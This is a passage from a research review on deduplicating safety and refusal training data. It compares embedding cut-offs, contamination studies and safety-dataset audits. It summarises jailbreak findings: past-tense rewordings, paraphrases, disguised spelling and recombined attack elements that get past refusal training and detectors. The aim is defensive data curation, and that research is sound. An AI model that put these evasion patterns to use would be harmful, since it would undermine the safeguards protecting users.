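Tests with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates overstate how precise a filter would be on data where duplicates are rare. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested filters on 100 pairs of exam questions and their rewordings, plus 100 random pairs. They reported F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). A small sentence encoder with a cut-off of 0.5 had an F1 of 0.985 on algebra and sociology questions and 0.805 on US history, while a search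 for shared ten-word sequences found none of the rewordings. A filter would get an F1 of 0.985 if it found all 100 rewordings and wrongly flagged 3 of the random pairs. If only 4 in 10,000 cases were duplicates, a filter with those error rates would have a precision of 1.3%.

Yang and colleagues also found that no single cut-off suited every subject. A cut-off of 0.8 would work for algebra but miss many reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would wrongly flag many algebra questions as duplicates. A safety dataset may have the same problem, since it covers subjects as different as malware and self-harm.

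### Cut-offs compared with human ratings

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, applied a cut-off of 0.8 to 1,379 ordinary sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. After the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 24.5% of the pairs had a rating of at least 0.8 and counted as truly similar. The recall column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Encoder | Pairs above 0.8 | Precision | Recall |
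|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 52% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 72% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 70% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 89% |
| e5-base-v2 | 82.6% | 29.6% | almost 100% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | almost 100% |

With gte-base, the filter was barely better than picking pairs at random. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, more than a third of the flagged pairs were not close in meaning by this standard. *AprielGuard* and *STAR-1* used that encoder with a looser cut-off of 0.7. The precision of their filters could be higher or lower than in this test, because it depends on how common true duplicates were in their data and how similar the two texts in each of the other pairs were.

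Tacheny's remedy is to fit, for each encoder, an increasing function that converts the cosine s to the human scale. The simplest one is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

with a and b chosen to match the ratings of 5,749 other pairs. After this step, a cut-off of 0.8 had a precision of 79% to 86% with every encoder. But the function never changes the order of the pairs, so a stricter cut-off on the raw cosine would have selected the same ones. Calibration makes it easier to choose a cut-off and to switch encoders. It doesn't help an encoder tell duplicates from near misses.

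The fitted function also depends on who rated the pairs and how. On a dataset with a different rating method, calibrating the raw cosines increased the average gap between all-MiniLM-L6-v2's scores and the human ratings from 0.046 to about 0.137.

Even the best cut-off for a task can be poor. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) tested a range of cut-offs on hand-labelled pairs of scientific hypotheses, using a Gemini encoder. The best cut-off was 0.89, with an F1 of 0.72. If precision and recall were equal at that cut-off, more than a quarter of the accepted pairs would be wrong. Two hypotheses that both mentioned a "covert influence" but made different claims had a cosine similarity of 0.875.

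Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, defined duplicates by their function. They built a system that stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar prompts, so two prompts match if one answer is correct for both. On 45,000 prompts, the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily, and the best cut-off varied widely from prompt to prompt. Schroeder and colleagues therefore estimate a separate cut-off t for each stored prompt:

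Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

Here s is the similarity and γ controls how sharply the probability rises. The system queries the model for a new answer often enough to keep the error rate below a limit the user sets.

This definition would fail on refusal training data. One stock refusal is an acceptable answer to almost any harmful request, so almost all harmful requests would count as duplicates of each other.

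### Duplicates of test questions in Olmo 3's training data

The most detailed calibration on real training data comes from research on contamination, which means training data that gives away the answers to test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They counted a training example as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. The search had four steps:

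1. They embedded about 260 GB of text, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data. The encoder had 8 billion parameters and ranked second on a standard leaderboard.
2. For each test question, they found the 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets with the highest cosine similarity.
3. They took either the 100 closest of these texts or a random 100, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each was a duplicate.
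4. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

The test questions came from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. To check the first judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But when the test question was a special case of the training example, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. These rates are rough because most are based on only about 20 pairs.

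The share of true duplicates rose steadily with similarity. It was under 1% below a cosine of about 0.35, climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8, although few pairs scored that high and the exact share is uncertain. The curve is based on 128,408 pairs, almost exactly 100 for each of the 257 MBPP tasks in each of the five datasets, so it probably describes only MBPP.

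Such a curve gives the share of duplicates at each level of similarity, which is not the same as a filter's precision. A filter flags everything above its cut-off, and most of those pairs usually lie just above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finds the following:

| Similarity | Pairs | Share that are duplicates | Precision with the cut-off at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
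| above 0.90 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 900 | 50% | 54% |
| 0.70–0.80 | 9,000 | 10% | 14% |

With a cut-off of 0.70, 14% of the pairs the filter flags would be duplicates. Raising the cut-off to 0.90 would increase that share to 90%, but the filter would then catch only 90 of the 1,440 duplicates in the table.

Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical cut-off because the curve is steepest there. That cut-off may be reasonable for finding pairs to check, but it would be a bad rule for deleting data, because on a curve that levels off at 60% to 85%, probably fewer than half of the pairs near its midpoint are duplicates.

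The closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems but only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, which are harder. About 76% of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among their 100 closest matches (75.9% in the main text, 77.5% in an appendix), so for nearly half, a duplicate existed but something else ranked above it. Recall is unknown for both sets because nobody judged the pairs outside the top 0.1%.

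Methods based on wording did far worse. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination procedures, which developers use to remove test questions from training data, on the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The comparison favours embeddings, since an embedding search had found these duplicates. But embeddings did no better when the encoder was unsuitable and the cut-off was high. A code-embedding model with a cut-off of 0.8 removed 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates.

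In a sample of 2,350 duplicates, the most common type was a different problem with the same underlying algorithm, at 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP. Paraphrases in the same language made up only 10% and 19%, respectively. An encoder might therefore do better on a dataset whose duplicates are mostly paraphrases.

The rate of 4 in 10,000 used above also comes from this study. For MBPP, 40% of the pairs from the top 0.1% were duplicates, and 40% of 0.1% is 0.04%. This rate is uncertain because an appendix reports tens to about a hundred duplicates per MBPP task among roughly 350 million texts, whereas a rate of 0.04% would give 140,000. That count may include only the duplicates that the judge saw. If it includes all duplicates, they are more than a thousand times rarer than 4 in 10,000, and any filter on the whole corpus would have even lower precision.

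Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing similarity cut-offs with a small model that classifies pairs directly, and they trained a first version for MBPP. On 560 new pairs, it caught 125 of 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 420, a precision of 98%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 99% if 40% of the candidates were duplicates, as in the top 0.1%, but only about 5% if 4 in 10,000 were. The 5% is probably too low, because most pairs in a whole corpus are easier to reject than the ones in the test. Still, this drop in precision supports Ralev and colleagues' suggestion to use embeddings only to find candidates. The search can return many false matches as long as it finds most of the duplicates.

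### What models learned from rewordings and exact copies

Training a model on reworded test questions can raise its score almost as much as training it on the originals. Yang and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 28.7% on the GSM-8K test without such training, 95.3% after training on rewordings of the test questions, and 100% after training on the questions themselves.

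Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to other questions. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions (the seen questions) and then tested it on both halves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MBPP (programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries that a computer program generated from logical clues) and HumanEval, a separate programming test. The reworded mysteries had a new story and, in some versions, different facts about the innocent suspect.

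| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen | MuSR, unseen | MBPP, seen | MBPP, unseen | HumanEval, after MBPP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Rewordings | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Close neighbours that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, exact copies and rewordings each added about 20 points on both seen and unseen questions. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on seen questions and 2 on unseen ones, while rewordings added 9 and 7. Close neighbours that were not duplicates barely helped on either benchmark, so a high similarity score did not mean that a text had the same training value as a duplicate.

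The result for unseen MBPP questions is weak evidence by itself, because each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the gap between rewordings and exact copies is only 4.8 points. The HumanEval gap of nearly 18 points is much harder to attribute to chance. But the reworded examples also had new solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote with a comment above every line of code. Some of the gain may come from those solutions rather than the varied wording.

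Results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, did not fit the pattern. Exact copies added 11.5 points on seen puzzles and 6.5 on unseen ones, while paraphrases changed the scores by about 2 points or less. Puzzles with reordered clues, new categories and new wording lowered both scores by more than 8 points. Close neighbours lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%. All these results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles.

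In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 questions was:

| Model | No duplicates | Exact copies | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
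| Qwen3.5, 9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

Training on rewordings clearly beat training on ordinary data in all three models, but it did not clearly beat training on exact copies in any of them, although the result for Olmo 3 came close (p = 0.084). On the seen questions, the two Qwen models scored 99% and 100% after training on exact copies, and 74% and 78% after training on rewordings. The Qwen models seem to have memorised the copied questions, but on new questions they improved about as much from rewordings as from exact copies.

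A model can therefore learn something from rewordings that it does not learn from exact copies, even when the rewordings add no new content. MBPP is the best example of this. Neither experiment compares training on one version of a text with training on several different versions, which is the choice involved in deduplication. That comparison would need one run with a single version of each question and another with the rewordings added.

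There is also a reason to expect the benefit of rewordings to shrink as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* gives a formula for how many independent examples a dataset is worth when n texts express only K different meanings:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

where ρ is the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning and not from surface form. Take 10,000 requests that express 1,000 meanings. With ρ at 0.1, they are worth about 5,000 independent examples, and with ρ at 0.9 only about 1,000. The paper's gradient measurements suggest that ρ rises with a model's capability. But the formula describes gradients in next-word prediction, and the paper's own training runs used exact repeats and models of at most 344 million parameters. They don't show whether a capable model stops benefiting from reworded harmful requests.

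### The missing calibration for harmful requests

These training results all concern mathematics, programming, reasoning or general knowledge, where two questions can be called duplicates if solving one is enough to solve the other. This definition doesn't apply exactly to refusal, because a model may refuse one phrasing of a request and answer another.

No published study appears to have plotted a comparable curve for harmful requests, showing how many pairs were judged to be duplicates at each level of similarity. *Intent Laundering* counts the pairs above a series of similarity cut-offs in safety datasets but does not measure how many are true duplicates. *EUDAIMONIA* describes a manual review but gives no separate count of the near-duplicates the reviewers found.

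*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) scores pairs of prompts, including harmful ones, on a scale where 1 means clearly different tasks. A 5 requires that both prompts have the same intent and difficulty, ask for the same content, and call for the same decision to answer or refuse. Pairs with the same intent but a clear shift in difficulty, scope or specificity score lower. Labeling pairs this way would separate many of the cases that encoders confuse, such as a harmful request and a harmless one that closely resembles it, but it would not show whether a model learns anything from a second phrasing of the same request.

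A developer could use such a scale to check a planned cut-off. Most of the work is judging perhaps 100 random pairs from each band of similarity, after which the precision can be calculated as in the invented table above. If 70 of 100 pairs in a band are duplicates, the true share is probably between 61% and 79%, which is precise enough to tell a usable cut-off from a bad one. The sample should include pairs from below the cut-off, because that is where the duplicates the filter misses are.

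## How reworded and obfuscated harmful requests are scored, and what models learn from them

Researchers have tested how models respond to reworded and disguised versions of harmful requests, although nobody seems to have calibrated similarity scores on them. Such a version can be close to the original in embedding space or far from it, and training on it can teach the model something new or nothing. A similarity filter uses only the distance, so it makes the right choice in two of the four cases:

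| | Redundant for the trained model | New for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Close in embedding space | The filter deletes it, correctly. Example: most plain rewordings of a request the model already refuses | The filter deletes it, which is a wrong removal. Examples: some small changes of grammar; harmless requests modelled on harmful ones |
| Far in embedding space | The filter keeps it, which is a missed duplicate. Possible example: new combinations of familiar disguises | The filter keeps it, correctly. Possible example: a type of attack unlike any in the data |

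The filter treats both cells in a row the same way, so its error rate depends on how many texts fall into each. Which cell a text belongs in also depends on the model being trained.

### Plain rewordings

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) seem to have made the only direct measurement of similarity between harmful requests and their rewordings, in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used language models to generate about 1,000 paraphrases of each, plus a more varied set of about 1,000 related questions. For most of the requests that a model refused, at least one of these natural-sounding questions got an unsafe answer.

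The share of individual paraphrases that draw unsafe answers matters more for choosing training data. Three of the six models in the detailed comparison gave no unsafe answers to the original requests and gave unsafe answers to only 1.5% to 2.5% of the paraphrases, so most paraphrases would probably have taught them little. The number of failures per request had a standard deviation about two to three times its average, so a few requests accounted for many of the failures. In the talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) summed up the result by saying that safety training generalises "partly, but not completely".

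A developer who deletes paraphrases at random would therefore mostly delete redundant ones. Similarity does not reliably identify the 2% that are not redundant. Addepalli and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and used Gecko, an encoder from Google, to compare the questions with the originals. The success rate fell as they raised the minimum similarity for a question to count, but at a minimum of 0.7, about 80% of the original requests still had at least one question in the varied set that got an unsafe answer. If those questions had been in a training set, a filter using the same encoder and a cut-off of 0.7 could have deleted them as duplicates.

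This measurement has two weaknesses. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 29% of the original requests, so some of the failures had nothing to do with rewording. A higher minimum also leaves fewer questions to try, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds even if similarity has no effect.

Classifiers that rate a model's answers can have the same kind of rare but large failure. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) replaced a standard refusal with a series of reworded refusals and scored them with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The average safety score was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every rewording, compared with 0.999 for the original. These averages hide large differences on individual prompts. For each rewording, the score on at least one prompt differed from the original's by more than 0.87.

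*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) adds rewordings to 2,000 harmless requests to find cases where a model answers one version and refuses another. A rewording must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original, measured with MiniLM-L6-v2, to count as having the same intent. *AprielGuard* and *STAR-1* used an encoder from the same family and discarded texts that scored above 0.7. A pair of requests with a similarity of 0.75 would be a useful test case in the first project and a duplicate in the other two.

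### The past-tense experiment

Putting a harmful request in the past tense is the clearest case of a small rewording that was new to a model. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that all ten models they tested, including two early reasoning models, refused harmful requests much less reliably when they were reworded this way.

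They then tested whether training could close the gap. They made 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests and paired each with the same one-line refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on them. Each run used the same number of refusals but a different number of ordinary conversations. They then tried each of 50 other harmful requests 20 times, and counted a request as a failure if any attempt got an unsafe answer. They also tested 100 harmless requests on the same topics.

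| Share of refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations (calculated) | Past-tense harmful requests with an unsafe answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The test requests were not in the training data, so the model must have learned something general about past-tense requests that its earlier safety training had not taught it. A filter that deleted past-tense versions as duplicates would have removed the examples that taught it this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not try fewer than 394 rewordings, so the rewordings may still have been largely redundant with one another.

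Nobody measured how close the rewordings were to the originals in embedding space, and many of them changed more than the tense. Putting them in the "close but new" cell assumes that an encoder would give them high similarity scores.

With 5% refusals, the fix stopped the model from giving unsafe answers to the test requests, but the model also refused 22% of the harmless ones. The stock refusal may have contributed to these wrong refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is a problem, and on both. Training on explanations alone led to the fewest wrong refusals across safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples. A deduplication filter that embeds only the requests would not detect a stock refusal repeated across the answers.

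Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusals carry over between languages but not between tenses because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages and differently in different tenses. They did not measure these representations. If they are right, an encoder that places the same request in different tenses close together is a poor guide to which requests the language model represents similarly.

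Developers have since changed how they train for safety. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking with safe completion, which focuses on whether the answer is safe. The past-tense result shows that a small rewording can be new to a model, but developers can't use it to determine which rewordings are new to a model trained with safe completion.

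### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Refusals can also spread further than they should. Xue and colleagues, who reduced wrong refusals with harmless requests made by removing the harmful part of harmful ones, also measured how far refusals spread as requests became less like the training data. They had GPT-4o rewrite these harmless requests in three steps. The first rewrite kept all the content in different words, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop several. They then fine-tuned an uncensored version of Llama 3 and counted how many of these harmless requests it refused:

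| Harmless request | Before training | After training on refusals only | After training on a mix with harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the mix, rewording alone lowered refusals by less than one percentage point, so refusals carried over almost completely from one wording to another. Dropping content lowered them by up to 26 points. The past-tense result showed the opposite effect of rewording, which suggests that models generalise across some kinds of rewording but not others. A single similarity score does not distinguish between them.

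Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect in the model's hidden states. They compared ordinary chat requests with the harmless remainders of the training requests, averaging the cosine similarity over the later layers of a fine-tuned Llama 2. The requests that the model refused were more similar to these remainders than the ones it answered were. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because they took the vectors at the last word of the request, just before the model begins its answer. Two requests may have had similar vectors because the model was about to refuse both.

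The most useful result for data selection came from changing the harmless training data. When Xue and colleagues trained a model on the harmless requests that most resembled harmful ones, it refused 21% of ordinary chat requests, compared with 55% and 60% when they used the second and third rewrites instead. Deleting these requests as near-copies would therefore increase wrong refusals. Training on them did weaken the defence slightly, as 8.0% of harmful requests got through, compared with 3.5% and 4.2% for the rewrites.

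### New combinations of familiar elements

A request can also look unlike anything in the training data and still be made of familiar parts. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new attacks on language models recombine elements of earlier ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract these elements from 32 research papers. According to their project page, the papers date from November 2022 to November 2024 and yielded 16,901 elements, which the researchers compressed into a dictionary of about 397.

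A dictionary of this kind represents each item x as a weighted sum of a few entries:

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

The d's are dictionary entries, the w's are their weights, and all other entries have a weight of zero. To test the idea, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and then tried to reconstruct elements of later attacks. They needed only five to seven entries per element on average. As they added more of the earlier attacks, the reconstructions improved and then levelled off, which suggests that later attacks contained less and less new material.

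A similarity filter could miss an item made entirely of known parts. Suppose the item's embedding is an equal mix of the embeddings of k known entries, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Its cosine with each entry is then 1/√k, which is 0.45 for five entries and 0.38 for seven. These values would be far below any published cut-off, and a hardness score based on distance could rank the item as unusually difficult. Real entries are not perpendicular, so the actual values would differ.

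Such combinations are still useful for training. Dabas and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B on varied combinations of the elements. This made the models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, while wrong refusals stayed low. They also found that defending against complex attacks required training on combinations of more elements. Learning each element separately is therefore not enough for a model to handle every combination.

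A new combination may therefore be redundant for a model that has trained on many other combinations, but new for one that has seen each element only in isolation. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* supports the "far but redundant" cell only in the first case, and only indirectly, because reconstructing an attack from earlier elements does not measure what a model would learn from it. The finding that a wider range of elements helped more than additional data suggests that developers could check coverage by counting the elements and combinations in a dataset, instead of measuring distances between whole requests.

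### Attack types that a detector has not seen

If new attacks were mostly recombinations of earlier ones, a detector should recognise types that were missing from its training data. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested this with a version of BERT fine-tuned to separate attacks from ordinary prompts. They removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and tested the detector on that type. It missed between 0% and 8% of the attacks, depending on the type, compared with an average of 1.7% when all types were included.

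Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a type is, the more often the detector misses it. The 8% came from the type they considered most distinct, but that is a single type with only ten hand-labelled examples. Another classifier labelled the other attacks with an accuracy of just over 80% or better, so some examples of a "missing" type may have remained in the training data. A prompt could also belong to several types at once. The low miss rates fit the idea of recombination at least as well as the conclusion about distinctness.

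In the same study, Hawkins and colleagues trained a separate classifier on fixed BERT embeddings, and it missed 19% to 27% of known attacks. Classifiers that used only weighted word counts missed 4% to 15%. Fine-tuning the whole BERT model reduced the miss rate to 1.7%, so the model could learn to distinguish attacks from other requests even though its fixed embeddings captured the difference poorly.

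Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, compared embeddings with a signal taken from a model's reaction to a text. Attention weights record how much a language model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one. Siska and Sankaran measured how much small models drew on their standing safety instructions after reading a prompt, and trained a classifier on those weights. They tested it on 269 known attacks and on 577 new variants that language models had generated from known ones. The table gives F1 scores, with each detector set so strictly that more than 99% of the prompts it flagged were attacks:

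| Detector | Known attacks | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Attention weights of Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention weights of Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At this level of precision, an F1 of 0.85 means that the detector caught about 74% of the attacks, and 0.67 means about 50%. The classifier using ada-2 embeddings therefore missed about half of the new variants, which must have differed in embedding space from the attacks it was trained on. That difference would be useful in deduplication, because the filter would keep the variants in the dataset.

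The comparison does not show that attention is generally better than embeddings. The classifier using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 barely lost accuracy on the new variants, and one of the two attention-based classifiers did worse than both embedding-based ones. In addition, the ordinary prompts in the test were simple factual questions, which are easy to tell apart from most attacks.

Word counts performed well in Hawkins and colleagues' test but worst in Siska and Sankaran's. The results probably differ because Hawkins and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same sources, with shared vocabulary, while Siska and Sankaran drew theirs from different datasets.

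### How disguised spelling affects embeddings

Obfuscated requests disguise their wording with unusual spelling or encoding. Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens, using a fixed vocabulary. The most common kind of tokenizer builds its vocabulary from single bytes, roughly single characters, by repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text. A frequent word such as "tomorrow" therefore becomes one token, while an unusual spelling such as "tmrrw" is split into several short ones.

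In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) built a defensive filter on this effect. A 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 when disguised, so the average token shrank from 4.8 characters to 2.1. They disguised about 20,000 ordinary prompts in five ways and flagged any text whose average characters per token fell below a threshold, which was about 2.7 to 2.9 depending on the tokenizer. This separated plain from disguised text with over 99% accuracy, even for texts only a few tokens long.

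The filter has also been proposed for cleaning training data. That makes sense for removing text that someone has planted, but a refusal dataset may contain disguised requests on purpose, and the filter would delete those too. Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the filter needs a second check to avoid flagging it.

An encoder has to produce its embedding from these short, rare tokens, and frequency bias may also distort their scores. In *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) measured how far unusual spelling moves a sentence's embedding. They altered about 1,000 ordinary English sentences in the ways people write on social media and embedded both versions with LASER, an older multilingual encoder. They also checked whether each altered sentence's nearest match was its original. The candidates included near-copies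 of the originals with a changed name, number or causal claim.

| Change to the sentence | Average cosine with the original | Wrong nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| Common misspellings | 0.96 | 7.9% |
| Keyboard typos | 0.93 | 19.6% |
| Missing or extra spaces | 0.91 | 22.8% |
| Symbols in place of letters | 0.78 | 68.6% |

When symbols replaced letters, most sentences were closer to some other sentence than to their own original. A filter with a cut-off of 0.85 would keep the average disguised version, but one with a cut-off of 0.7 would delete it and could also match it with a sentence with a different meaning. LASER predates the encoders in most safety pipelines, so a newer encoder might do better or worse.

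Training can repair much of this. Nishimwe and colleagues trained a second encoder to give altered sentences the same embeddings that LASER gave the originals. The average cosine similarity for sentences with symbols rose from 0.78 to 0.99, wrong matches fell to 3.0%, and accuracy on a standard similarity test barely changed.

However, a better encoder is not always safer for deduplication. It would place disguised requests close to their plain versions, so a filter would start to delete them, even if the language model still needed them to learn to refuse disguised text. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that safety training carries over to some encodings but not to others. A developer who wants to keep disguised examples could label them and compare only requests with the same kind of disguise.

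### Whether texts cluster by disguise or by content

Using clusters to check coverage by type of harm can also mislead. The check will miscount disguised texts if the encoder groups them by disguise, and it won't show which disguises are missing if the encoder groups them by content.

How an encoder scores reworded or obfuscated requests seems to depend on what it was trained or instructed to represent. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, trained small BERT models to tell plain from disguised sentences and then measured distances in one of them. Two plain sentences were 1.7 apart on average, while a plain and a disguised one were 24.3 apart, so the texts grouped mainly by disguise, which is unsurprising in a model trained to separate them. The closest plain and disguised sentences were only 1.0 apart, which Mashaido and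 Das take as a sign of fragility. However, this is one pair among a very large number, and some "disguised" sentences may hardly have been altered because the changes were applied at random.

Without such training, instructions to the encoder can help it group texts by attack technique. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, clustered attack templates after telling the encoder to represent how a text was built. The clusters matched the attack technique about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and clearly less well without that instruction. A developer could therefore cluster the same dataset twice, once by content and once by construction. No published test appears to have compared the two groupings on disguised harmful requests.

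In LASER's embedding space, English with symbols in place of letters was further from plain English than translations into about a third of the languages in the test set. Sources disagree on whether translations are also redundant for the trained model. Contrary to the Llama 3 developers' experience, two studies cited by Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training carried over from English to other languages, although one of them concerned toxic text more than refusals. The answer may vary with the language and the model.

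### Training on full and deduplicated refusal data

No published study seems to have trained one model on a full refusal dataset and another on a semantically deduplicated version, then compared what they refuse.

The closest experiment tested exact repetition. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) studied models trained late in pretraining on a safety corpus of 219 million tokens, repeated to fill a budget of 500 million, and measured how much refusal behaviour they lost in later training. A single pass over the corpus had most of the effect of the repeated version, with closely matching results on one set of harmful requests and effects in the same direction on another. Repeating the texts about 2.3 times therefore added little, but we can't infer from this how much texts with different wording would add.

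Outside safety, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that a large language model's developers embedded their fine-tuning problems together with the answers and removed the most similar 10% to 20% without harming the model's core abilities. Much of the repetition was in generated programming data, where many answers followed the same pattern.

That result supports the "close and redundant" cell, but a test of core abilities could easily miss the losses that matter for refusals. If a model fails on 2% of paraphrases, its average score barely changes. A comparison for refusal data would need several wordings of each harmful request, some disguised, along with harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.

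## Audits of duplication and coverage in safety datasets

Researchers audit safety datasets to find how many requests are repeats and which kinds of harm are missing. Most published audits cover test sets, but researchers also reuse the same requests for training.

### Duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HarmBench (200 in its standard version) are two of the most widely used safety test sets, and several later datasets borrow from them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter embedded every request with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder also used in *AprielGuard* and *STAR-1*, and computed the cosine similarity between every pair within each dataset. They called a request duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached the cut-off, and otherwise unique. For comparison, they drew random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school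 mathematics questions.

At a similarity cut-off of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench was duplicated, compared with about 6% of a same-sized sample of 520 mathematics questions from GSM8K. Over 45% of AdvBench was still duplicated at 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of a same-sized sample of 200 GSM8K questions. Matching the sizes mattered because the larger GSM8K sample had a higher share of duplicates.

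A filter would delete fewer requests than these percentages suggest, because it keeps one from each group. For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one request per group at a cut-off of 0.9, which left 207 requests from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench. The 32 HarmBench requests that counted as duplicated at 0.85 therefore no longer count at 0.9, whereas some AdvBench requests still count as duplicated at 0.99.

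Repeats also make test results look more certain than they are. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, checked 200 harmful queries for duplicates without an encoder, using the Jaccard index of their eight-character sequences. At a cut-off of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant, which left 162. A confidence interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. The same calculation for AdvBench at 0.9 gives √(520/207), or about 1.6, if the requests in a group always get the same result. All 38 redundant queries came from one of the four sources, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, so an overall duplication rate can hide a single repetitive source.

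### Shared phrases or shared intent

Cosine similarity alone can't establish that two requests share malicious intent, though Golchin and Wetter take a high score as a sign of both shared intent and shared sentence structure. The two datasets rely heavily on stock phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught", which can raise the similarity between requests for different harms. For example, the invented requests "Write a tutorial on how to commit identity theft" and "Write a tutorial on how to commit insider trading" concern different crimes but share seven of their nine words.

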